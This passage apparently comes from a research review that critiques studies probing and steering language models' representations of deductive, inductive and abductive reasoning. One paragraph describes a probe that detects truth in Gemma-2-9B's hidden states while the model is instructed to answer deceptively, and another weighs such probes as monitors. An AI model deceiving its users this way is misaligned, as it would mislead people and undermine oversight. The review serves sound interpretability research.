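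The size of the gap is hard to interpret because it depends on two unknowns. Let f be the fraction of questions on which the model adapts its reasoning to the intended type, and let r be the fraction of solutions whose type the cosine method recognises. If all other matches happen by chance, then

agreement = ⅓ + ⅔ × f × r

An agreement of 42.5 per cent makes f × r about 0.14, where f is the share of questions on which the model adapts and r is how often the method recognises a solution's type. This could mean that the model adapts on only 14 per cent of the questions and the method always recognises the type, or that the model adapts on every question and the method recognises the type 14 per cent of the time. Testing the method on solutions of known type would help to distinguish these cases.

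One reason to expect a low r is that the descriptions use abstract terms such as "modus ponens", while the solutions are about tortillas, genes and rocks. Two texts that use the same type of reasoning can have different hidden states, because hidden states also reflect topic and wording. The doubtful ARC labels lower the agreement too, since a correct deduction on the pea-plant question would count as a mismatch. But topic and format could raise the agreement. An αNLI solution compares two explanations whatever reasoning produced it, so it resembles the abductive description.

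Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the model uses "a largely uniform strategy" for all three types, and cite the regression, the steering test and the written solutions as evidence. The regression would have given the same result whatever the model did. The steering test could easily have missed a large effect, and the method for classifying solutions is unvalidated. The model may still use a uniform strategy, but these experiments provide little evidence for it. Sahoo and colleagues suggest counting the explicit syllogisms, eliminated hypotheses and listed patterns in each solution as a more direct analysis. That would still describe only what the model writes, which may differ from how it reaches its answer.

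### Models that encode validity but always answer yes

Some models encode the answer to a logic question but fail to give it. *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026), which Klein cites, examines this kind of mismatch between how models represent logical validity and how they behave. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an extreme example. Qwen3-0.6B, a small relative of Qwen3-14B, had to judge whether a sentence followed from some premises. It answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, although the correct answer was "no" in half of them.

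A linear probe on the same trials was 89.8 per cent accurate. Given one valid and one invalid case, it ranked the valid one higher 96.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers tested it on logical structures they had left out of its training, it ranked at least 90 per cent of such pairs correctly for each of the 30 structures.

Part of this success came from the candidate sentence alone, which was often enough for a probe to guess the label. A negated sentence, for example, may sound less plausible. The clearest test used pairs in which the invalid sentence contained the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, as in "Ann taught Bob" and "Bob taught Ann". The probe ranked only 59.2 per cent of these pairs correctly without the premises, where chance is 50 per cent, but 91.5 per cent with them. The hidden states therefore do contain information about how the sentence relates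 to the premises.

A model that always says "yes" when asked whether an argument is valid could still be using information about validity. Suppose it says "yes" whenever a score is above zero, and the score is 4 for valid arguments and 2 for invalid ones. Validity changes the score, but the answer is always "yes" because both scores are above zero. With a threshold of 3, the model would answer correctly.

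*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to almost every question in a test of chains of relations, even though a probe could identify the correct answer perfectly for some relations. When the model gave different answers to two logically equivalent wordings of a question, the researchers copied late-layer hidden states from the run on the original wording into the run on the reworded version. This often restored the original answer. They suggest that a default towards "yes" was overwhelming usable information. But copying a whole hidden state late in the network may also copy an answer the model has already chosen, so this result does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

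### When a failed intervention is informative

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested a probe direction and steering on a single concept, whether a gain or loss is on paper or realised. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after one they have realised by settling the account. Walsh and Barkett wrote 756 matched pairs of prompts about paper and realised outcomes, and computed the direction as the average difference between the paired prompts' hidden states in Gemma 3 4B. The direction also separated new prompts written by a different model. They then steered Gemma along this direction while it chose a bet of between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

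Pushing towards "realised" with a strength of 50 raised the average bet by about 7 francs, and pushing towards "paper" with the same strength raised it by about 12. The median change was zero in both cases. If the model used the direction to choose its bets, the two pushes should have had opposite effects.

To check whether the steering could affect anything, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each scenario as paper or realised. Steering at a strength of 100 raised the share of "realised" labels only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0 per cent. This small effect makes the first result harder to interpret, because Gemma may ignore the direction when it bets, or the steering may have been too weak to show that Gemma uses it.

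*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) handled the same problem more strictly by specifying a positive control, a case where the intervention ought to work, before running the main test. Steering the model towards a different answer at the point where it writes its answer should have changed what it wrote. This changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers called the causal test uninterpretable and drew no conclusion from it. The steering test on Qwen3-14B would have benefited from such a control. Its random vectors show that the pushes were strong enough to change answers, but not that a vector of this kind could change the style of reasoning if the model used the direction.

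### Directions that a model partly uses

A probe's direction can also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model has been told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

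Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for the probe-only features and 1.0 per cent for random ones. The probe-only features clearly affected the answers too, though less than the shared ones.

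In other cases a simple direction carries nearly all of the effect. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of prompts with different stated facts, and transferred information from one run of Qwen3-8B to the other. Let h be the final token's hidden state in one run and h′ its hidden state in the other. The researchers changed h only along a direction v of length 1:

new h = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

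If h is (2, 5), h′ is (6, 1) and v is (1, 0), the new state is (6, 5), with the first number taken from the other run and the second unchanged. When v was the average difference between paired prompts, this replacement had almost as much effect as copying the whole hidden state, while replacement along random directions had no effect.

The same method could test whether a model uses a direction for reasoning type, provided the type can be inferred from the answer. Abe and colleagues' matched questions nearly meet this condition, because the same premises about white balls have different correct answers under the abductive and deductive instructions. Researchers could run both versions and copy only the component along the supposed abduction direction from the abductive run into the deductive run. If the model uses that direction to select the type of inference, its answer should change from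 "neither conclusion follows" to "the balls were in the bag". Copying the whole hidden state would serve as a positive control, and copying the component along a random direction should leave the answer unchanged.

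## Do steering vectors for the three kinds of reasoning show that they are independent?

Wang and Lei made each of their three "reasoning vectors" by comparing a language model's successful attempts at one type of reasoning with its failed ones. They argue that the three types have distinct representations because steering with the vectors raised the models' scores and the vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. But a model that used a single mechanism for all three types could produce both results.

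### From two prompts to a vector

The deductive questions came from JustLogic, where the model reads a paragraph of premises and labels a statement true, false or uncertain. The inductive questions came from DEER, which gives a few facts and a template for the rule that explains them. The abductive questions came from ART, the collection of short stories used for αNLI. Each type again came from its own dataset, so any difference between the types could be a difference between the datasets.

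Wang and Lei gave the model every question twice, once with a strong prompt and once with a weak one. For deduction, the strong prompt lists seven argument forms, such as modus ponens, and asks for a brief logical reasoning process. The weak prompt leaves out the list and asks only for the answer. They kept only the questions the model got right with the strong prompt and wrong with the weak one. For each attempt, they averaged the layer-13 hidden states over all the tokens the model wrote, which gave one "success" point and one "failure" point per question.

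They then trained a separate probe for each type to distinguish successes from failures:

p = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the averaged hidden state, θ is the list of weights used as the reasoning vector, b is a constant, and σ converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Wang and Lei steered the model by adding the reasoning vector to the hidden state of every token it wrote.

All the successes came from the strong prompt and all the failures from the weak one, so a probe could reach perfect accuracy by detecting which prompt the model had received. This would be easy for deduction, because one prompt asks for written reasoning and the other does not. So the "deductive" vector may simply point towards writing out steps. Comparing successes and failures under the same prompt would have avoided this problem.

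### How much steering helped

Wang and Lei tested three models. The scores for deduction and abduction are percentages of correct answers. For induction they used METEOR, which measures how closely the wording of the model's rule matches a reference rule.

| Model | Type | Unsteered | Steered | Gain | Gain when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Deductive | 48.95 | 55.22 | 6.27 | 2.45 |
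| Llama-3.1-8B | Inductive | 26.36 | 27.13 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Abductive | 32.27 | 39.19 | 6.92 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Deductive | 56.86 | 57.33 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Inductive | 24.52 | 26.49 | 1.97 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Abductive | 54.67 | 55.74 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Deductive | 56.12 | 57.63 | 1.51 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Inductive | 16.68 | 17.24 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
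| GPT-OSS-20B | Abductive | 45.09 | 47.19 | 2.10 | 0.44 |

For the first three columns of numbers, the model always chose the most probable next token. The last column is an average over five attempts in which it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities.

All 18 gains are positive, which would be surprising if the vectors had no effect. But the largest gain, for abduction in Llama, almost disappears when the model samples its answers. Sampling alone raised Llama's score from 32.27 to 39.01, about as much as the vector did.

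Llama's abductive scores are also strangely low. One is only 32 per cent, although each question has two options and guessing would score about 50. Qwen3-14B got 91.2 per cent on questions from the same stories. The scoring program may have misread many of Llama's answers. If so, steering could raise the score by changing the format of the answers, without improving the model's choice of explanation.

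The scoring rule for deduction and abduction could also raise scores without more correct answers, because Wang and Lei excluded responses that ended without an answer. Suppose a model gets 490 of 1,000 questions right, and steering makes it reach the length limit before answering 100 of the questions it had got wrong. Its score would rise from 49.0 to 54.4 per cent with no new correct answers. Reporting the number of excluded responses in each condition would show whether this happened.

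Scores also depended on the strength of the steering, rising at moderate strengths and falling at high ones. Wang and Lei do not explain how they chose the strengths for their main results. If they picked the strength that scored best on the test questions, even a useless vector would tend to show a small gain.

The reported results don't include steering with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of each gain depends on the vector's direction. They also don't include steering deductive questions with the abductive vector. If each vector controlled one type of reasoning, it should improve performance on that type more than on the other two.

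### Where the types lie is a separate question

Each vector separates success from failure within one type. The angle between two such vectors doesn't show whether the types themselves occupy different regions.

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. Deductive successes are at (1, 0) and deductive failures at (−1, 0), while inductive successes are at (0, 1) and inductive failures at (0, −1). The direction from failures to successes for deduction is at right angles to the one for induction. But no straight line can separate the deductive states from the inductive ones, because the line segment between the deductive points crosses the one between the inductive points at (0, 0).

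Two types of reasoning can also have the same success direction and still be linearly separable. If deductive failures are at (0, 0) and successes at (1, 0), while inductive failures are at (0, 5) and successes at (1, 5), both types have the success direction (1, 0), but a straight line separates them. The cosines that Wang and Lei measured are therefore compatible both with perfectly separated types and with types that no linear probe could separate.

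### Right angles are normal in 4,096 dimensions

Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and in so large a space almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. Take any vector of length 1 and rotate the axes so that it lies along the first one. Its cosine with a second vector of length 1 is then just the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1. If its direction is random, no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/4,096. The cosine is therefore zero on average, with a standard deviation of

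1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

About 95 per cent of pairs of random vectors have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, or an angle between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) relies on this in its control experiments, where random vectors are almost perpendicular to the tested direction without adjustment.

Wang and Lei describe most of the cosines in their heatmap as close to zero, which is also what three random vectors would give. The vectors are probably not entirely random, since steering with them tended to help, but noisy estimates can make even a strong common direction hard to see in the cosines.

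Even if the true success direction were the same for deduction and induction, noise could make the estimated vectors nearly perpendicular. Suppose each estimate is the true direction, with length 1, plus random noise of length 3. The noise in one estimate is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the other and to the true direction, so the cosine between the estimates is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. With noise of length 7, the cosine is about 1/50, or 0.02, well within the range for random vectors.

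The probe's weights are probably very noisy, particularly for induction. DEER has only 438 training questions, and Wang and Lei kept only those where the strong prompt succeeded and the weak one failed. That leaves at most 876 points in 4,096 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can almost always separate so few points perfectly. Many different hyperplanes will do so, which means the training data only loosely determine the weights.

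Researchers could measure the noise by training two deductive vectors on separate halves of JustLogic. If the cosine between these two were also near zero, a near-zero cosine between deduction and induction would not be evidence that they are independent. Researchers could also train a deductive vector on another dataset to see how much vectors for the same kind of reasoning differ across datasets. Wang and Lei acknowledge that they did not examine transfer between datasets.

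### Perpendicular vectors can do the same thing

Perpendicular steering vectors don't necessarily have different effects on a model's answers, though researchers often treat right angles as a sign of independence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that moving a hidden state along one of two perpendicular directions leaves its position along the other unchanged.

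Steering vectors at right angles to each other can have the same effect on a model's accuracy. Suppose accuracy depends on x + y + z, where x, y and z are the three numbers in a hidden state. Adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) raises this sum by the same amount. Something like this may have happened when Wang and Lei used their vectors on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Llama scored 76.26 per cent without steering, 78.31 with the deductive vector, 77.75 with the inductive vector and 78.24 with the abductive vector.

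Wang and Lei take these results as evidence that the vectors carry over to new tasks. The gains were also similar, which suggests that the vectors share an effect. Word problems mostly require working out what follows from the given quantities, so a vector specific to abduction should have helped less than one specific to deduction. The gap between them was only 0.07 points, or about one question in GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319. For example, all three vectors might make the model write out more steps or finish more of its answers.

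The vectors could even affect the model through the same component. Suppose each vector has length 1 and is the sum of 0.2 times a shared unit vector c and 0.98 times a unit vector of its own, with these separate unit vectors perpendicular to one another and to c. The cosine between any two steering vectors is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which would look like almost complete independence on a heatmap. But each steering vector moves the hidden state along c about 13 times as far as a typical random vector of the same length would. If only the component along c affects the model's output, all three vectors have the same effect.

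The angles between steering vectors also depend on how the model stores its information. Suppose a later step computes 2x + 3y from a hidden state (x, y). The model could instead store u = x + y and v = y, and compute 2u + v. The output is the same for every input, but the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that the formal theory behind steering vectors links independence to right angles under a "causal inner product", which need not agree with the ordinary cosine.

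In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), removing one direction from the hidden states changed how strongly the model expressed another direction perpendicular to it. Perpendicular directions can therefore affect each other, so independence should be tested by intervention. Researchers could remove the deductive direction and check whether the abductive direction keeps its usual strength in later layers and still improves abductive answers.

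### Training the vectors to point closer together

Wang and Lei then tried to improve the vectors by making them share information. They trained all three again at the same time, adding two terms to the usual probe losses:

total loss = probe losses + 0.1 × L_com + 0.01 × L_sub

The complementary loss, L_com, is the negative sum of the cosines between the vectors, so it falls as their directions become more similar. The subspace loss, L_sub, is meant to preserve what is specific to each type of reasoning. It is the squared length of the part of each vector that lies outside a subspace chosen for its type.

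They built the subspaces from sparse autoencoder features. For each type of reasoning, they divided each feature's average squared activation in successful attempts by the same average in failed ones. They kept the features with the highest 10 per cent of ratios, then selected the 3,000 of these with the strongest average activation. Each feature has a direction in the space of hidden states, and the 3,000 directions together span the subspace.

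Steering with the refined vectors gave the best score for every model and type of reasoning. In Llama, deduction rose from 55.22 with the original vector to 56.46, induction from 27.13 to 27.55, and abduction from 39.19 to 40.95. The largest gain over the original vector was for abduction in GPT-OSS-20B, from 47.19 to 50.50, which is about the score expected from guessing.

This result counts against treating the right angles between the original vectors as a property of the model. Refinement finds different vectors without changing the model's weights, and vectors trained to point closer together steered better. The near-zero cosines therefore reflect one way of extracting vectors, and the same hidden states also allow vectors that are more similar.

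It is less clear that sharing caused the improvement, because only the combination of L_com and L_sub helped. When Wang and Lei removed L_sub and kept L_com, Llama's deductive score was 51.88, compared with 55.22 for the original vector, and its abductive score was also slightly lower than the original. When they removed L_com and kept L_sub, all three scores were lower than with the original vectors. Varying the weight of L_com from 0.01 to 1 and that of L_sub from 0.001 to 0.1 changed the results little, so the exact amount of sharing may not matter much.

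The subspaces are also too large to keep the vectors distinct. Two subspaces of 3,000 dimensions in a space of 4,096 must share at least 3,000 + 3,000 − 4,096 = 1,904 dimensions, and all three must share at least 808. The vectors could become identical within these shared dimensions without increasing L_sub. GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states have only 2,880 dimensions, so 3,000 features would normally span the whole space and L_sub would have no effect, unless Wang and Lei used fewer features for that model.

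### Words, features and attention heads

Wang and Lei looked for more specific signs of each type of reasoning by measuring how much each vector raised the probability of every token in a text. They then picked out the short phrases with the largest total increase. These included words such as "therefore" and "since" for the deductive vector, and phrases such as "more plausible" for the abductive vector. Those for the inductive vector included general statements about insects' body parts and the deepest place in the ocean.

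These phrases fit the definitions of the three types, but also the three datasets. Both abductive prompts ask which hypothesis "more plausibly explains the observations", so "more plausible" is a natural phrase in any answer. If the abductive vector also made "plausible" more likely in answers to JustLogic questions, that would be better evidence that it encodes a way of reasoning.

They also compared which autoencoder features were active on each dataset. To measure the similarity of two datasets, they took the smaller of each feature's two activations, added these up to get the shared activation, and divided twice that sum by the total activation across both datasets. For example, if three features have activations of 4, 0 and 2 on one dataset and 2, 2 and 2 on another, the shared activation is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, the total is 12, and the similarity is 2 × 4 / 12, or about 0.67. Without steering,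 the similarity was 0.600 between deduction and induction, 0.474 between deduction and abduction, and 0.441 between induction and abduction.

This overlap is substantial for types that are supposed to have distinct representations, but it is not good evidence of shared reasoning either, because some features respond to things that all the answers have in common, such as English grammar. The overlap between two unrelated datasets, such as recipes and film reviews, would be a useful baseline. With the refined vectors, deduction and induction became more similar (0.655), while abduction became less similar to both (0.425 and 0.414). Wang and Lei suggest that this is because deduction and induction both rely on evidence. The subject matter could also explain it, since ART consists of stories about people and DEER of general facts.

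Wang and Lei also tested individual attention heads in Llama. They saved each head's output without steering, then ran the model with steering and restored the saved outputs one head at a time. If restoring a head's output changes the result a lot, that head carries much of the vector's effect. Some heads stood out for only one type of reasoning, such as head 29 in layer 27 for abduction. Head 14 in layer 31, the last layer, stood out for all three, and Wang and Lei suggest that it supports reasoning in general. Because it is so late in the model, it might instead help produce the answer regardless of the type of reasoning. Either way, the three vectors act partly through the same head.

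### A single direction for reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present evidence for a general reasoning direction. They compared questions that need reasoning with questions that mainly need recall, such as naming a country's capital. They averaged the hidden states at the last token before the answer for each group, then subtracted the recall average from the reasoning average to get their vector.

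Hong and colleagues used six groups of questions, three for reasoning and three for recall. The reasoning groups were two sets of maths problems, one of them in several languages, and the reasoning half of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The recall groups were a set of factual questions, a Chinese humanities exam and the recall half of MMLU-Pro. They divided MMLU-Pro by asking GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each question needed.

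In all four model families studied, one direction separated the reasoning groups from the recall groups across subjects and languages. For Llama 3 8B, an MMLU-Pro question's position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of the question. Layout cannot explain this correlation, because the two halves of MMLU-Pro share the same layout. Numbers and formulas might, because they may be more common in questions that need reasoning.

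Steering towards reasoning along this direction improved all four models' answers to maths problems, including a version of GSM8K with altered numbers, while steering towards recall improved their answers to the recall half of MMLU-Pro. This is stronger evidence than a gain on every task would be, because a vector that only made the models write more carefully should not help one kind of question when added and the other when subtracted. In Llama 3 8B, steering raised accuracy on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro from 24.2 to 33.5 per cent and on GSM8K from 49.0 to 53.1 per cent.

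Hong and colleagues did not divide reasoning into types, so their result is compatible with further directions for deduction, induction and abduction. But it offers a candidate for the common component in Wang and Lei's vectors. Researchers could compute a reasoning direction r of length 1 for the same model and remove it from each vector:

new θ = θ − (θ · r) r

If the gains on GSM8K disappeared, the three original vectors would have been helping by making the model more likely to reason in general. If each new vector still helped its own type of reasoning and not the others, that would be evidence that the model represents the three types separately.

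### People judging one argument by two standards

Wang and Lei write that their finding contradicts cognitive science, which they describe as tracing all three types of reasoning to a common set of mental operations. But one of the works they cite, a 2010 study by the psychologists Evan Heit and Caren Rotello, supported the view that deduction and induction involve different processes.

Its method goes back to an experiment in Lance Rips's *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001). Some participants judged whether an argument's conclusion was necessary, and others judged whether it was plausible. One argument was "Car X strikes a wall, so Car X slows down". *How many kinds of reasoning?* (Lassiter and Goodman, 2012) reports that people generally accepted such arguments as plausible but not as necessary. Both groups judged the same arguments, so the difference must come from the question.

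A single process could still explain this. People might place every argument on one scale of strength and demand more strength before calling a conclusion necessary. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, call this the criterion-shift account. They tested it with a measure of how well people distinguish valid from invalid arguments:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of valid arguments that people accept, and F is the share of invalid arguments that they accept. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If the strengths of valid and invalid arguments form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres. Moving the threshold changes H and F but leaves d′ the same.

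In a 2009 experiment by Rotello and Heit, people judging necessity accepted 94 per cent of the valid arguments and 6 per cent of the invalid ones. People judging plausibility accepted 95 per cent of the valid arguments and 17 per cent of the invalid ones. The reported d′, a measure of how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, was 3.31 for necessity and 2.56 for plausibility, so a shift in the threshold for accepting an argument could not account for the results.

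*Memory, reasoning, and categorization* (Hayes, Heit and Rotello, 2014) reviews further evidence, including findings that the similarity between premises and conclusion affected judgments of plausibility more than judgments of necessity, while logical validity affected necessity judgments more. Under time pressure, people's deductive judgments became more like their inductive ones. A model with two independent kinds of information, logical correctness and fit with associative knowledge, explained the data better than a model with a single scale.

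Even in that model, deductive and inductive judgments both use the same two kinds of information, in different proportions, rather than each having its own mechanism. If deduction weighted correctness and association by 0.9 and 0.4, and induction weighted them by 0.4 and 0.9, the cosine between the two sets of weights would be about 0.74. Two processes can therefore underlie the two types of reasoning even when the angle between those types is far from a right angle.

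Lassiter and Goodman showed that one scale can also produce different values of d′. In their model, apart from some random responses, the chance that someone accepts a conclusion is its probability given the premises, raised to a power that depends on the wording of the question. A probability of 1 stays the same, because 1 to any power is 1. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.85 with the fitted power for "plausible" (0.24) and 0.38 with the one for "necessary" (1.38). Both powers are relative to a conclusion with neither word. In their experiment, changing "plausible" to "necessary" lowered acceptance of invalid arguments from 82 to 41 per cent and raised d′ from 0.63 to 1.15.

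Later work strengthened the case for one process. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, tested a large set of models on three collections of data and rejected every two-dimensional model they could test. The only testable model that fitted all three collections had one dimension of argument strength, with separate thresholds for deduction and induction. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, reached the same conclusion from three more experiments.

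Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, explain why a difference between tasks is weak evidence for two processes. A change in argument strength may have a large effect on one kind of judgment and a small effect on another because acceptance rates cannot go above 100 per cent. They recommend looking at the order of the conditions instead. If a single scale underlies both judgments, and people accept argument A as necessary more often than argument B, they should not accept A as plausible less often than B. A reliable reversal would count against a single scale.

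The psychological evidence is therefore divided, though the later analyses favour one process, and it covers only deduction and induction. Wang and Lei's cosines neither confirm nor contradict it, because the angle between two success directions does not show how many processes produce a judgment. Testing a language model for reversals would be a closer comparison. Researchers could ask the model about several hundred arguments, once with "necessary" and once with "plausible", and record the probability of "yes" each time. Reversals that persisted across different wordings would be evidence that the model does more than apply two thresholds to one scale.

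## Are steps of reasoning separable when wording and topic are controlled?

Sahoo and colleagues, like Wang and Lei, took each type of reasoning from its own dataset. Three other studies avoid this confound by varying wording or topic separately from the label, and all three find structure in the hidden states that differences between datasets cannot explain. None of them tests induction or abduction, so they mostly show that models distinguish different kinds of deductive work.

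### Eight operations within the same solutions

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) labelled individual steps of written solutions instead of whole questions. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B solved problems from two collections, one of general mathematics and one of questions that require a known theorem. The researchers kept 500 to 700 correct solutions from each model on each collection. A single solution may recall a formula, make a deduction and do arithmetic, so a probe can't identify the kind of step by recognising the collection.

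GPT-5 divided the solutions into short passages, or spans, and labelled each with a category based on George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*. The main analysis uses eight common categories. Extraction restates information from the problem, direct mapping turns it into symbols, and decomposition splits the problem into parts. Recall retrieves a formula or rule. Deduction draws a conclusion from known premises, such as that x is at least 4 because it is a whole number greater than 3. The other three are algebraic manipulation, arithmetic and stating the final answer.

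Seven people checked a sample of 84 spans, three to a span. All three agreed on the label for 50 spans, and at least two agreed for 81. GPT-5's label matched the majority for 64 of the 84, or 76 per cent, whereas random labels would match about one in eight. This is reasonable agreement, and much better than the agreement on types of reasoning in ARC. But GPT-5 labelled both the training spans and the test spans, so a probe can raise its score by learning any consistent mistakes it makes.

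### How the probe scores a span

Jeong and colleagues represented each span by the hidden state of its middle token or by the average over its tokens. They reduced these hidden states to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points vary most, without using their labels. They then applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find directions in which the group averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. The eight group averages differ along at most seven dimensions, so LDA reduces each span to seven numbers, z.

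For deduction, the probe's direction runs from the average of all the other training spans to the average of the deductive ones:

d = (μ_deduction − μ_other) / ‖μ_deduction − μ_other‖

A new span's deduction score is z · d, its position along this direction. The other seven operations each have their own direction.

The training set had up to 300 spans per operation, for a total of 2,333 for Qwen3-8B. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane in 128 dimensions has almost no chance of separating that many randomly labelled points, so this probe was far less able to memorise its training set than the one on Qwen3-14B. The test spans came from different solutions than the training spans, although 14 of Qwen3-8B's 608 questions appeared in both sets.

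The main measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen span of the target kind scores higher than a randomly chosen span of any other kind. Suppose three deductive spans score 5, 4 and 1, and two other spans score 3 and 0. There are six ways to pair a deductive span with one of the others, and the deductive span scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

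### Comparing hidden states with words and position

A high AUROC could still come from surface cues, because final answers come last and words such as "recall" or "therefore" may reveal the type of step. So Jeong and colleagues trained two baselines on the same labels. The position-only classifier uses only which of 50 equal intervals of the solution a span occupies, and the text-only classifier uses only how often each word occurs in the span.

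| Model | Position only | Text only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

These are AUROCs averaged over the eight operations. In Qwen3-8B, the hidden states put about 6 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 15 per cent for word counts. The improvement is large, but word counts alone already order most pairs correctly. Without the word-count baseline, an AUROC of 0.849 from hidden states might have looked like strong evidence that the model represents operations.

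The comparison also favours the hidden states, because the text-only classifier gets only the word counts of a single span. Attention can give a hidden state information about the original problem, all the earlier steps and the span's position in the solution. A fairer baseline would combine position with the words of the span and the text before it. GPT-5 assigned every label by reading the text, so a good enough reader could recover them from the text alone. The gap shows that the hidden states contain more information than the span's word counts, but all of that information could still come from the text.

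Narrower tests make it less likely that the probe relies only on position or vocabulary. When Jeong and colleagues compared only spans from the same fifth of a solution, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B stayed between 0.916 and 0.973, so position is not the main cue. They also listed the words most typical of each operation and tested the probe on spans that contained another operation's typical words. The average AUROC was 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen3-8B, deduction had the lowest AUROC, at 0.835. These spans could still contain typical words of their own operation, so the test weakens vocabulary cues but doesn't remove them.

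Another test held the token constant, using words such as "so", "that" and "the", which are common in both deduction and decomposition. In Qwen3-8B's early layers, the hidden states for these words were mostly mixed together. In the middle layers, they separated by the reasoning operation of the surrounding span, so token identity alone can't explain the separation. But attention gives every token information about its context, so the hidden states for "the" would probably also separate by topic, such as triangles or probabilities.

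### Where the signal comes from

Jeong and colleagues then ran the model again on the same text but stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The token's score for the correct operation fell, which shows that the earlier text helps to produce the signal.

As a comparison, they had GPT-5 label passages of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* by function, such as question, response or speculation. Probes for these labels were much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.551 averaged over the layers, against 0.936 for probes for the operations trained on equally few spans. Masking the previous 30 tokens lowered the scores for the mathematics, with significant decreases for five of the eight operations but not for deduction. It did not lower the scores for the novel overall.

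The masking experiment tests what causes the signal, but not whether the signal affects the models' behavior. Jeong and colleagues did not steer the models along the operations' directions, and they describe their analysis as diagnostic.

The signal also has little to do with whether a step is correct. The researchers applied the probes to solutions in which Qwen3-8B had reached a wrong answer. With averages over each span, the AUROC for deduction was 0.927 on steps with a factual or logical error and 0.950 on steps without one, so the probe apparently detects the kind of step even when the model makes a mistake in it.

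### How much this says about deduction

Deduction is one of the harder operations to detect. Its AUROC, averaged over layers 10 to 30 of Qwen3-8B, was 0.927, the lowest of the eight operations, which averaged 0.97. Jeong and colleagues also report a measure of precision. If a monitor flagged test spans in order, starting with the highest deduction score, about 65 per cent of the flagged spans would be deductions on average, compared with about 13 per cent if it flagged spans at random. A monitor based on this signal would do better than chance but still raise many false alarms.

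"Deduction" also has a narrower meaning here than in logic textbooks. Rearranging x + y = 10 into y = 10 − x and working out that 10 − 3 is 7 are both valid inferences from premises, so a logician would count them as deductive, but the probe separates them from "deduction". The hidden states for two steps can therefore be separable even when both steps are deductive in the textbook sense. If a probe separated deduction from induction on matched questions, researchers would still need to check whether that difference was greater than the difference between two kinds of deduction.

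Induction was one of the 28 categories available to GPT-5, but GPT-5 used it only twice for Qwen2.5-7B's solutions, twice for Qwen3-8B's and six times for Gemma4-31B's. Abduction had no category. The nearest was "hypothesis formation", which covers guesses based on observed patterns or partial reasoning and so mixes abduction with induction. GPT-5 used that label 162 times for Qwen3-8B's solutions. Jeong and colleagues used at most 120 spans per operation when they repeated their experiment on Llama-3-8B, so the existing data may be enough for a rough test of hypothesis formation against deduction.

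All the labels also describe text the model has written. At the middle token of a span, the model has already produced half of the step, so the hidden state may simply reflect the kind of sentence being written. Probes on the first token of each span showed a similar pattern, which suggests that some of the information is present from the start.

### One concept in six forms

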